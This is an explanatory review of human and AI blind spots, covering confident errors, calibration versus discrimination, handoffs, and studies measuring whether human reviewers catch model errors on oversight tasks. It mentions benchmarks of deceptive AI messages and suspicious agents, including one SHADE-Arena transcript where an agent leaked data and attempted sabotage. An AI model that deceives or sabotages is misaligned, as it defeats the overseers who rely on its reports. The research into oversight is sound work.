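# Human and AI blind spots: what each side misses and when control should pass between them

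## What is a blind spot, and what is passed between a person and an AI system?

A blind spot is a recognisable type of case that a person or an AI system repeatedly gets wrong without any internal warning. People and AI systems often have different blind spots, so in principle each could cover for the other if the right one were deciding at the right moment. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) try to establish when that happens and how to bring it about.

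Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, illustrate the problem with a driving example. A car learns to drive in a simulator that has plenty of cars and trucks but no ambulances. It drives better there than a person could, because it practises at length and some of its sensors are more accurate than human perception. On a real road, however, it treats an ambulance like any other vehicle. Its human partner knows what an ambulance means, but she is uncomfortable among large trucks and mostly keeps to roads without them. Either of them would make bad mistakes driving the whole way. If the car drives near trucks and the person drives near ambulances, they avoid most of those mistakes. The driver's discomfort around trucks is an assumption of the model the researchers use to test a method for passing control, not a finding about people in general.

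The ambulance part of the example resembles real incidents. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a call to action to developers of automated vehicles over "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the regulator had documented driverless cars that entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA named no companies or particular incidents, so it is unclear whether a gap in training caused the interference, as in the example.

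### Errors with a pattern, and errors without a warning

Suppose the driver also has ordinary lapses, doing something slightly wrong one time in five, anywhere on the road. These lapses are random error, because knowing where she is doesn't help predict the next one. Her trouble with trucks is systematic error, because it is concentrated in one region, and anybody who knows the region can predict it. A second try, or a second driver of the same kind, reduces random error, since a lapse seldom happens twice in the same place. Neither reduces systematic error. For example, ten cars trained in the same simulator will all drive on when they encounter the ambulance.

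Language models make stubborn errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined a class of wrong answers that models had given with high confidence. When the models answered each question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, they kept producing the identical fabrication for 68.4% of these errors.

Formal definitions of a blind spot pin down the "region" part. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count a situation *s* as part of a blind spot when

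Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, chosen action) > ε.

Here Q\* is the total reward to expect from an action if everything after it goes as well as possible, and ε is a tolerance, so the condition picks out only serious errors. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea for image classifiers. It defines a blind spot as a set of images that share a concept people can put into words, and on which the classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. Requiring a shared concept rules out sets assembled just by collecting errors. For example, if a classifier gets 90% of pictures of zebras with people right, its accuracy on the other 10% is zero, but that doesn't make those pictures a blind spot or show that the classifier cannot handle zebras with people.

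A systematic error is not always a blind spot. A student who always struggles with long division may know this and ask for help. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) separates "known unknowns", where a model errs with low confidence, from "unknown unknowns", where it errs with high confidence. In the paper's example, a classifier is trained on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour alone is enough to sort these pictures, so the classifier may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels every white dog a cat, with high confidence.

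An earlier paper, *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), explains why the confidence does not drop. Its simulator-trained car will "confidently keep driving" past an emergency vehicle because a road with an ambulance and a road without one look the same in the car's internal description of the world. Any confidence score the car computes from that description must therefore be the same for both roads. The score might be high or low, but the ambulance cannot lower it, and more practice in the simulator will not change that. In the 2019 version, the sensors do register the difference, but training has taught the car to ignore it, with much the same result.

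People have something comparable called a deep blind spot, a lasting pattern in their beliefs, motives or habits that they do not see even when looking for it.

A low-confidence alarm therefore catches known unknowns but can miss confident errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) compares it to a teacher who rechecks only the answers a student hesitated over. In one test condition, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six labs gave 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. A second, provisional scoring of the same test put the share at about 50%, so the figure depends heavily on who marks the answers.

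### Calibration and discrimination

"Good confidence" can refer to two different properties. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) defines both for people and machines. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, so somebody who says 75% on many questions should get 75% of them right. Discrimination, which the paper calls metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 with perfect separation.

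Ten cases are enough to distinguish the two. Ana, Ben and Carl each predict rain or no rain on ten days, and each gets three days wrong.

| Forecaster | Confidence on the 7 right calls | Confidence on the 3 wrong calls | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Ben | 90% | 60% | 81% | 1 |
| Carl | 60% | 90% | 69% | 0 |

Ana makes ten calls, each with 70% confidence, and gets seven right, so she is perfectly calibrated. But if each right call is paired with each wrong one, all 21 pairs are tied on confidence. If a colleague offers to recheck any call below 75%, he gets all ten, and if he lowers the threshold to 65%, he gets none. Her confidence can't help him choose which of the ten to recheck.

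Ben is badly calibrated, since he is never right when he says 60% and always right when he says 90%, but the colleague still receives exactly the three calls that need rechecking. Carl looks well calibrated because his average confidence is within one percentage point of his success rate, but the colleague rechecks Carl's seven good calls and never sees the three bad ones. If all three bad calls were for days of sea fog, Carl has a blind spot for sea fog.

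GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, behaved rather like Ana once researchers rescaled its confidence scores to correct its overconfidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) analysed 554 of its placement decisions in a collaborative task. Of these, 296 (53%) were correct, but the model's average confidence was 97%. Rescaling brought average confidence down to 53% and removed almost all of the gap. AUROC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62, because rescaling lowers all the scores together and so hardly affects how the answers rank.

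*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) also found that better calibration did not necessarily identify more errors across a set of safety-related judgement tasks. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. Agreement within committees of human raters did no better, reaching 0.64.

Other ways of measuring a model's uncertainty have the same problem. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions without supplying the definitions that could settle them. Stated confidence, disagreement across ten samples, and the spread of votes over the options each scored about 0.62. *The Alignment Paradox* tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. It scored 0.78 on base models, which have had no training as assistants, and 0.51 on instruction-tuned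 ones.

These numbers are mostly above chance, so a model's confidence helps somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. At 0.62, if you pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 62 pairs out of 100. But the figures average over all the errors in a test, including those where the model's confidence was somewhat lower, and I would expect worse results inside a true blind spot.

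The case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found this on one narrow task, guessing an author's age from a passage. For five of six models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher on wrong answers. For three of them, sending low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have steered the reviewer away from the errors, as happens with Carl.

### Three ways to share a task

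In deferral and routing, the final answer comes entirely from either the person or the machine. Deferral means that one side declines to decide a case and leaves it to the other. For example, a postal sorting machine reads most addresses itself and drops the envelopes it cannot read into a tray for a clerk. Routing means choosing whose answer to use in each case. A rule, a supervisor or another program can make that choice, even after both sides have answered.

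In assistance, one side advises and the other decides. For example, a navigation app proposes a route, but the driver knows that the bridge is closed and takes another. The adviser passes on information, which may be an answer, a list of candidates or a piece of evidence, while responsibility for the decision stays with the side that decides. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are several options, a human-AI team may settle on one that neither side proposed at the start.

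People can also advise machines. In a letter to NHTSA, US Senator Markey (2026) described the remote operators who help guide self-driving cars through difficult or uncertain situations. If a car calls for help only when it is uncertain, it won't call when it confidently mistakes an ambulance for an ordinary van.

A handoff passes control while the task is under way. A driver using cruise control takes back control of the speed by touching the brake. In the other direction, automatic emergency braking takes over from a driver who has not reacted to the queue ahead. The car and driver described by Ramakrishnan and colleagues need handoffs in both directions, with the person taking the wheel near ambulances and the car taking it near trucks. Unlike the postal clerk, who can study her envelope for as long as she likes, whoever receives control in a handoff takes over a situation already in motion.

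### Better than either alone

The aim of all three arrangements is complementarity, which means that the person and the AI system together do better than either does alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this synergy and require the joint decision to be right more often than the AI's and more often than the person's.

A person and an AI working together can easily meet one condition and miss the other. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves the term "human augmentation" for the weaker result, in which a person with an AI beats the same person without it. It summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which, on average, people and AI together did better than unaided people but significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

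An invented set of 100 cases shows how much a person and an AI could gain as a pair. Both are right on 60 cases, only the person is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. The person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. The 10 cases where only the person is right are the opportunity. The 20 where only the AI is right are the override risk, because taking the person's answer there does harm. An oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever either side has one, would score 90, which is 10 more than the AI alone.

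Shi and colleagues show that the oracle's gain over the better side equals the smaller of opportunity and override risk. The better side's score already includes the cases both sides get right and the larger of the two quantities, so the oracle can add only the smaller. If one side is right on every case the other gets right, choosing between their answers cannot improve on that side's score, however accurate both are.

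The oracle does not exist, so a real pair has to settle its disagreements without knowing the correct answer. Agreement can also mislead them. If the person and the AI have read the same reports, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

### Human review as a safeguard

These distinctions matter now because human review has become a standard safeguard for AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this safeguard through law and products. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight as a main way of reducing risk. Chat services tell users to check important answers. AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own, stop to ask for approval, and each request is in effect a small handoff. Human judgement also enters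 earlier, when developers use people's ratings to train models, so the raters' errors can end up in the system they are rating.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. For example, suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer judging the same cases alone would also get 100 wrong. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, both will miss about 10 cases. If they both get the same 100 cases wrong, the reviewer will catch none of the system's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, increases the number of missed errors, because a reviewer who would have caught an error alone may accept it once the system has recommended it.

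## How often do people and AI systems get different cases wrong?

A reviewer can catch a system's errors only on cases that the reviewer would get right. Accuracy scores don't show how many cases the system gets wrong and the reviewer gets right, so researchers have to give the person and the AI the same questions and count four outcomes: both right, only the person right, only the AI right, and both wrong.

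### The most that selection can gain

Shi and colleagues write Ω for the opportunity (only the person is right) and R for the override risk (only the AI is right). If B is the share where both are right, then

person's accuracy = B + Ω

AI's accuracy = B + R

oracle's accuracy = B + Ω + R

The oracle beats the AI by Ω and the person by R, so it gains min(Ω, R) over the better of the two. No method of choosing between two finished answers can gain more.

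The same three lines show that R − Ω is the AI's accuracy minus the person's. Accuracy scores therefore give the difference between override risk and opportunity, but not the size of either. If the AI scores five points higher, override risk is five points larger than opportunity, but the two could be 6% and 1% or 30% and 25%.

The formal model of Campagner and colleagues assumes that people catch some of the positives that the AI misses and some of its false alarms. They call this the "broken leg" assumption, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In the example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg predicts that he won't. Campagner and colleagues call such cases relatively uncommon, but their model requires only that some of each kind occur.

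### 3,957 questions for both sides

Shi and colleagues measured the opportunity on tasks that resemble the oversight of AI. They assembled 3,957 items from 8 datasets in 6 domains: factual knowledge, values, unsafe actions by AI agents, deception, reasoning, and bias. They recruited 416 raters through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and collected 35,613 judgements in July and August 2026. Every item received three judgements in each of three conditions. Raters had help from an AI in two of the conditions, and the results below use only the 11,871 unassisted judgements from the third.

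Each item had three human raters, and their most common answer counted as the human committee's answer. The main comparison was with two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For Sonnet, the four outcomes were as follows.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (override risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
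| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

An oracle that always chose the correct side when either was right would fail only on the 22.0% of items that both got wrong. It would score 78.0%, which is 12.7 points above Sonnet, or about 500 more correct items. The committees and Sonnet were within three points of each other in accuracy, but on 28.2% of items exactly one of them was right. The results for Gemini were similar. Only the committees were right on 13.2% of items (the opportunity), only Gemini was right on 14.2% (the override risk), and the oracle would score 76.6%. The researchers' routing methods captured very little of this potential gain.

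The next table breaks down the Sonnet results by dataset for the 3,163 items set aside for testing. The last two columns show the oracle's accuracy minus each side's.

| Dataset | Question for the rater | Committee | Sonnet | Opportunity | Override risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune | Which of two AI replies did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 17.0% | 24.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | Is this AI agent behaving suspiciously? | about 61% | 68.9% | 16.0% | about 24% |
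| Liar's Bench | Is this AI's message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| BBEH-Safety | Logic puzzles, sarcasm, captions | 39.9% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 20.6% |
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true? | 71.0% | 72.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| SafeAgentBench | Should a household robot refuse this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that call for a web search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
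| Diff-Aware | Differences between groups, in law and medicine | 37.9% | 84.5% | 6.9% | 53.5% |

Knowing which side is better at each kind of task would not help much. Assigning each whole dataset to its better side, which mainly means giving the household-robot questions to people, would add about one point to Sonnet's overall score. The other 11 points of potential gain lie within the datasets, so capturing them requires choosing the better side question by question, for example among the deception questions.

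Some of the opportunity is probably luck. Attune and Liar's Bench offer two options per question, and on both, the committees and Sonnet scored about as well as a tossed coin. If you toss two coins to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, you should expect only the first coin to be right on about 25 questions and only the second on another 25. An oracle that picked the right coin whenever there was one would score about 75, but no real selector could, because nothing about a question indicates which coin is right. Disagreements between people and models follow some patterns, so luck doesn't explain all of the opportunity. But 12.7% is an upper limit, and part of it may be impossible to achieve with any method.

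The researchers required reference answers to be at least 90% accurate, so up to 10% could be wrong. These mistakes have a limited effect on yes-or-no questions, because they can credit the wrong side when the person and the AI disagree but can't create the disagreement. On one SHADE-Arena transcript, for example, raters who called the agent suspicious were marked wrong. When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had leaked data, and that the key seemed to record whether the agent's sabotage had succeeded.

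These human results come from committees of three people, and a single reviewer would be a riskier partner. On CulturalBench, individual raters averaged 60.2%, against 71.0% for committees. Replacing committees with individuals lowers the opportunity only a little, from 10.9% to 9.3%, but raises the override risk from 12.7% to 21.9%. A lone rater could therefore correct nearly as many of Sonnet's errors, but would be wrong on many more of the questions that Sonnet got right.

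### When a less accurate partner is more useful

If the committees' errors had nothing to do with Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on 37.5% × 34.7% = 13.0% of the items. They were both wrong on 22.0%. Shi and colleagues call the difference, here 9.0 points, the excess joint error, and it comes straight out of the opportunity:

Ω = Pr(person right) × Pr(AI wrong) − excess joint error

Questions that are hard for one side tend to be hard for the other. If errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been 62.5% × 34.7% = 21.7%, which is 9.0 points higher than the 12.7% in the table. Override risk would also have been 9.0 points higher, at 24.5% instead of 15.5%. The overlap in errors removes about two fifths of what an oracle could otherwise have gained.

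Rescaling the excess joint error into a correlation makes different pairs comparable. The correlation is 1 if two sources fail on exactly the same cases and 0 if their errors are unrelated. On the test items, it was 0.41 between the committees and the models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Sonnet alone scored 67.0% on these items. An oracle choosing between the two models would score 74.9%, and one choosing between Sonnet and a committee would score 79.1%. A second model could therefore add up to 8 points, and a human partner up to 12.

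The committees were slightly less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On all eight, they also got some questions right that both models missed. Shi and colleagues conclude that a less accurate judge can be a better partner than a more accurate one.

Suppose, for example, that a solver gets 80 of 100 questions right and is choosing between two partners. The first scores 78 but misses 18 of the solver's 20 errors, so she can correct only 2. The second scores 60 but gets 12 of those 20 right. He offers six times as many corrections, but he is also wrong on 32 questions that the solver got right, compared with 4 for the first partner. If the solver can't tell when to listen to him, he will do more harm than good. In the real study, the committees and Gemini were within about a point of each other in accuracy,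 so it doesn't show how useful a much weaker judge would be.

The overlap between models' mistakes matters because developers increasingly use one language model to check another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures this overlap with an index that corrects for chance, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by both being right. The study found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, a second model will become less useful as a check just as errors become harder for people to find. A correlation of 0.60 between models from two competing companies is consistent with that concern, although a single pair cannot establish a trend.

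### A smaller opportunity in an earlier study

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) put the opportunity at 8.9%. It used 1,886 items from nine sources, including long reading passages, graduate-level science questions and transcripts of deceptive AI assistants. About 420 people recruited through Prolific supplied the human answers. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, made 20 attempts at each item, and its most common answer counted as its response. The main analysis excluded one source because the model scored 98.3% on it. On the 952 remaining test items, people scored 49.9% by majority vote and the model scored 68.9%.

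The model's 19-point lead makes selection much harder. If the 8.9% refers to the same test items, override risk was 8.9 + 19.0 = 27.9%, so the person's answer would have caused about three errors for every one it repaired. In Shi and colleagues' study, the numbers of errors caused and repaired were nearly equal.

Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI clearly outperformed lay people, and Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both sides made errors. Each study partly selected for the result it got, so the rise from 8.9% to 12.7% does not show a change over time. The choice of raters and instructions may matter as well. Both studies used 106 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, but majority votes were right on 42% of the transcripts in Xu and colleagues' test set, while Shi and colleagues' committees scored about 61%.

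Nearly all the raters in both studies were crowd workers rather than subject specialists. Xu and colleagues' raters scored 44% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and trained scientists might have corrected many more of the model's errors. The "unassisted" raters in that study could also use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Those who asked a chatbot would probably have picked up some of its errors, which would make the measured opportunity too small. Shi and colleagues do not know how many of their raters searched the web.

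### Faces

Face recognition allows a cleaner comparison, because the task is always to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) took 363 pairs of photographs that two recognition systems had both got wrong and showed each pair to three people. In 126 of the pairs, the systems had mistaken two different people for the same person. The human panels repeated only 4.8% of these errors, or about six, so they could have corrected nearly all of them.

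People helped much less when the systems had failed to match two photographs of the same person. The study's same-person pairs also included some that the systems got right. The panels wrongly rejected about 30% of all the same-person pairs, and they tended to reject the same pairs as the systems. People also generally did worse on pairs that both systems had missed than on pairs that only one had missed. The two systems had learned from the same collection of about ten million images and gave almost identical answers overall. A third system trained on different images might have failed on different pairs.

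These panels were made up of ordinary people, and reviewers chosen for their talent with faces might do better. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgements of how similar faces look with those of six algorithms in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face-recognition ability, and the algorithms generally agreed most with those who scored highest. Roddel (2026) reports in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* that skilled recognisers matched the algorithms' judgements at least 15% more often, depending on the algorithm. For some algorithms, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

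The best reviewers may still catch many of an algorithm's errors, even though they are the ones whose judgments of faces are closest to the algorithm's. Two judges can agree more often simply because both are right more often. Suppose an algorithm is right on 90 of 100 pairs, and a reviewer whose errors are independent of the algorithm's is right on 70. They will agree on about 66 pairs, and the reviewer will be right on about 7 of the algorithm's 10 errors. A reviewer who is right on 90 pairs, also with independent errors, will agree with the algorithm on about 82 and be right on about 9 of its 10 errors. Dobolyi and colleagues measured agreement about similarity, not shared mistakes, so their result does not settle whether skilled reviewers have the same blind spots as the algorithms.

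An older experiment suggests that skilled people and algorithms can still complement each other. It had 184 participants, 87 of them professional face examiners. According to NIST, the US standards agency that took part in it, the best algorithms of the time performed as well as a highly trained professional. Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate* (2018) reports that trained experts did better with an algorithm as a partner than with another person, and better than the top algorithms did alone. The experts and the algorithms must therefore have made some different errors.

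### Does the opportunity shrink as models improve?

The opportunity can't be larger than the AI's error rate, so on a fixed set of questions it must eventually shrink as models improve. GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on the source that Xu and colleagues dropped, so the opportunity there is at most 1.7%. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a benchmark because models had nearly solved it. On one rejected task, finding backdoors hidden in computer code, the screening model scored 95.8%. So the 12.7% figure describes tasks that the researchers chose because models still fail at them, and it would be much lower for a random sample of what people ask models to do.

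Before a model gets that good, improving it can increase the gain from choosing between its answer and a person's in each case. Suppose a person is right on 70% of cases and the AI's errors are independent of hers.

| AI's accuracy | Opportunity | Override risk | Most that selection can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 15 points |
| 70% | 21% | 21% | 21 points |
| 90% | 7% | 27% | 7 points |

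The opportunity falls with each row of the table, but the possible gain over the better side is largest where the person and the AI are equally accurate. The gain is low in the first row because the AI is too weak to add much to the person, and low in the last row because the AI is so strong that the person can add little. By this measure, Shi and colleagues tested Sonnet close to the point where the possible gain is largest.

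They also ran Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on almost the same test items. On all eight datasets, Sonnet was more accurate and the opportunity for people was smaller. Excluding FACTS Search, where Qwen scored only 7.9%, the opportunity was about 18% with Qwen and 12% with Sonnet.

On some tasks, people were less likely to correct the stronger model's errors. Because a stronger model also makes fewer errors, it seems to leave people less opportunity to help on those tasks. In the household-robot questions, committees were right on about 60% of Qwen's errors but only 46% of those made by Sonnet, the stronger model. On the cultural questions, the shares were 52% for Qwen and 40% for Sonnet, though Sonnet's ability to search the web may explain part of that difference. On Attune and Liar's Bench, people corrected about the same share of each model's errors.

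This compares two models at one moment, and neither study tracked the opportunity across successive generations of a model. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini were available by late 2026, so the opportunity on these same items may already be smaller. A strong model can also create what Campagner and colleagues call the "dominance trap". In their analysis of seven clinical cases, a large advantage for the algorithm could make people correct it less often, so that they missed even the remaining opportunity.

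Shi and colleagues note that each new generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs for people to evaluate. People also give newer models harder tasks, and a model that has mastered last year's tasks may still fail often on these. Human reviewers can catch those failures only if they can still judge the work. Shi and colleagues say their experiments do not establish what will happen with systems that surpass human abilities.

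## What does each side systematically miss, and why?

People and AI systems can compensate for each other's blind spots only if somebody knows roughly where each side goes wrong. Experimental psychologists have studied human misses for decades and traced many of them to attention, expectation, tiredness and self-assessment. AI systems often miss things because of what their training data contained and what it lacked.

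### What people miss

People can look straight at something and fail to see it because they are searching for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. None of 25 people without medical training saw it, so expertise helped only a little.

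A radiologist looking for small pale spots notices whatever resembles one and discards the rest. This is efficient unless the rest contains something important, and nothing about the experience of searching warns her when it does. Psychologists call this kind of miss inattentional blindness.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were just as visible in each case, but volunteers who rarely found one gave up each search sooner.

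Reviewers of a good AI system are in a similar position. If the system errs in one case out of 100, "nothing wrong here" is nearly always the right verdict, and a reviewer may learn to reach it quickly. Nobody in the experiment was reviewing an AI, so its percentages may not apply to AI review. But the experiment suggests that making a system more reliable could make its reviewers worse at catching the remaining errors.

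People also miss more the longer they monitor. Norman Mackworth studied this for Britain's Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could keep a reliable watch, and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and had to respond whenever it jumped a double step. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with the rate then rising slowly to about 28%. Because the double jumps all looked the same, only the time spent watching could help predict these errors.

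People could plan around such lapses, for instance by taking breaks, if they believed they were prone to them. The bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself, makes them less likely to believe this. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on traits such as dependability and selfishness. Most rated themselves better than average. Some of them were, but too many made the claim for all of them to be right. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in this way, and asked the students how accurate their own ratings had been. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

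Pronin attributes the bias blind spot to people judging others by what they do but themselves by looking inward. Biases mostly work outside awareness, so someone who looks inward for a bias finds only sincere reasons. More introspection doesn't help, which makes the bias blind spot a good example of a deep blind spot.

A more pointed question can help, at least with factual judgements. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes an experiment in which Herzog and Hertwig asked people to answer factual questions, consider how their answers might be wrong, and then answer again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as when people simply answered twice. The question presumably works by bringing to mind contrary facts people already know. It is less clear that it would reveal a motive they have never noticed.

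### Features that training never made important

An AI system can also ignore something in plain view, if that thing never affected its performance in training. A very simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the model computes a prediction by multiplying each feature *x* by a weight *w* and adding up the results. After each training example, it adjusts every weight by

change in *w* = learning rate × (target − prediction) × *x*.

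Let *x* be 1 when an ambulance is on the road and 0 otherwise. In a simulator without ambulances, *x* is always 0, so training never changes its weight from the starting value.

A model can also fail to learn a feature that appears in training. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' example of black dogs and paler cats, whiskers would also help to tell the animals apart. But once the model sorts the pictures correctly by colour, its predictions nearly equal the targets, so the adjustments to its weights, including the weight for whiskers, shrink to almost nothing. Training would push the model to learn a second clue if the pictures included a white dog, but the model doesn't encounter one until training is over.

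Modern neural networks are far more complicated, but training still changes them only to reduce errors on the training examples. People learn about ambulances and whiskers from the rest of their lives, so they may notice features that were irrelevant in a particular training set.

### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

Some information is hard for a model to use because of the form it arrives in. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may partly explain why models struggle to write a string of an exact length, a task people do by counting on their fingers.

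Their benchmark collects 235 tasks that look easy for people but that AI has failed. In October 2025, the researchers asked each student in a graduate AI course for five questions that the leading chatbots had failed. The tasks include counting objects in a picture, solving small logic problems and drawing a dog with five legs. The researchers removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that people would find too hard, and then tested 38 models. The table compares two later models with two that were available when the students wrote their questions.

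| Model | Text questions | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |

Both companies' models improved greatly within a few generations, so a list of AI blind spots goes out of date quickly. Vision remained the weaker area. The best scores were 57% for counting objects in pictures and 42% for recognising attributes and patterns, although these categories had only 21 and 6 questions. The best image generator succeeded on 55% of the drawing tasks.

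Each model answered every text and picture question four times, which helps separate lapses from systematic errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 33.1% of its answers to picture questions wrong, and it failed all four attempts on 23.3% of the questions. Those questions account for about 70% of its wrong answers. Another attempt would seldom help with them, but a person could probably answer them at a glance.

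Giving the models a tool for running code raised the text score of GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, by 7.6 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 5.3. Santelmo and colleagues examined the failures and found that models often wrote correct code but miscopied the input into it, so the code counted the wrong letters.

The benchmark has no human scores, so "easy for people" is the judgement of the students and researchers. The students were also mainly trying to defeat two models, so the questions may fit those models' weaknesses better than other models'. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) did test people, on questions about the order and relative positions of objects. The questions were very easy for people and hard for most vision models, except the top reasoning models. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), four leading models averaged 58% on seven tests with simple geometric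 shapes. The gap in basic vision has therefore lasted through several generations of models, though the newest ones have narrowed it.

### Errors that a model corrects only when they come from someone else

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Only the labels that mark who is speaking differ. In Tsui's example, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is "3". The model politely corrects the 3 to 2 when it is in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when it is in the model's own reply.

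If the model lacked the knowledge, it would fail in both versions. Tsui therefore measures the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's),

where accuracy is how often the model ends up with the right answer despite the error. A value of 0 means that it recovers equally well from both, and 1 means that it never recovers from its own. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of very simple errors that came from the user and 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot on these questions was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Averaged over the simple questions and two sets of mathematics problems, it was 41%. For 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%.

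The test is precise but artificial, because Tsui inserted the errors into the model's "own" reply rather than letting the model make them. When three small models made errors of their own and Tsui presented those errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The 64.5% therefore shows that models can fail to use knowledge they have, but it doesn't estimate how many everyday errors they could correct.

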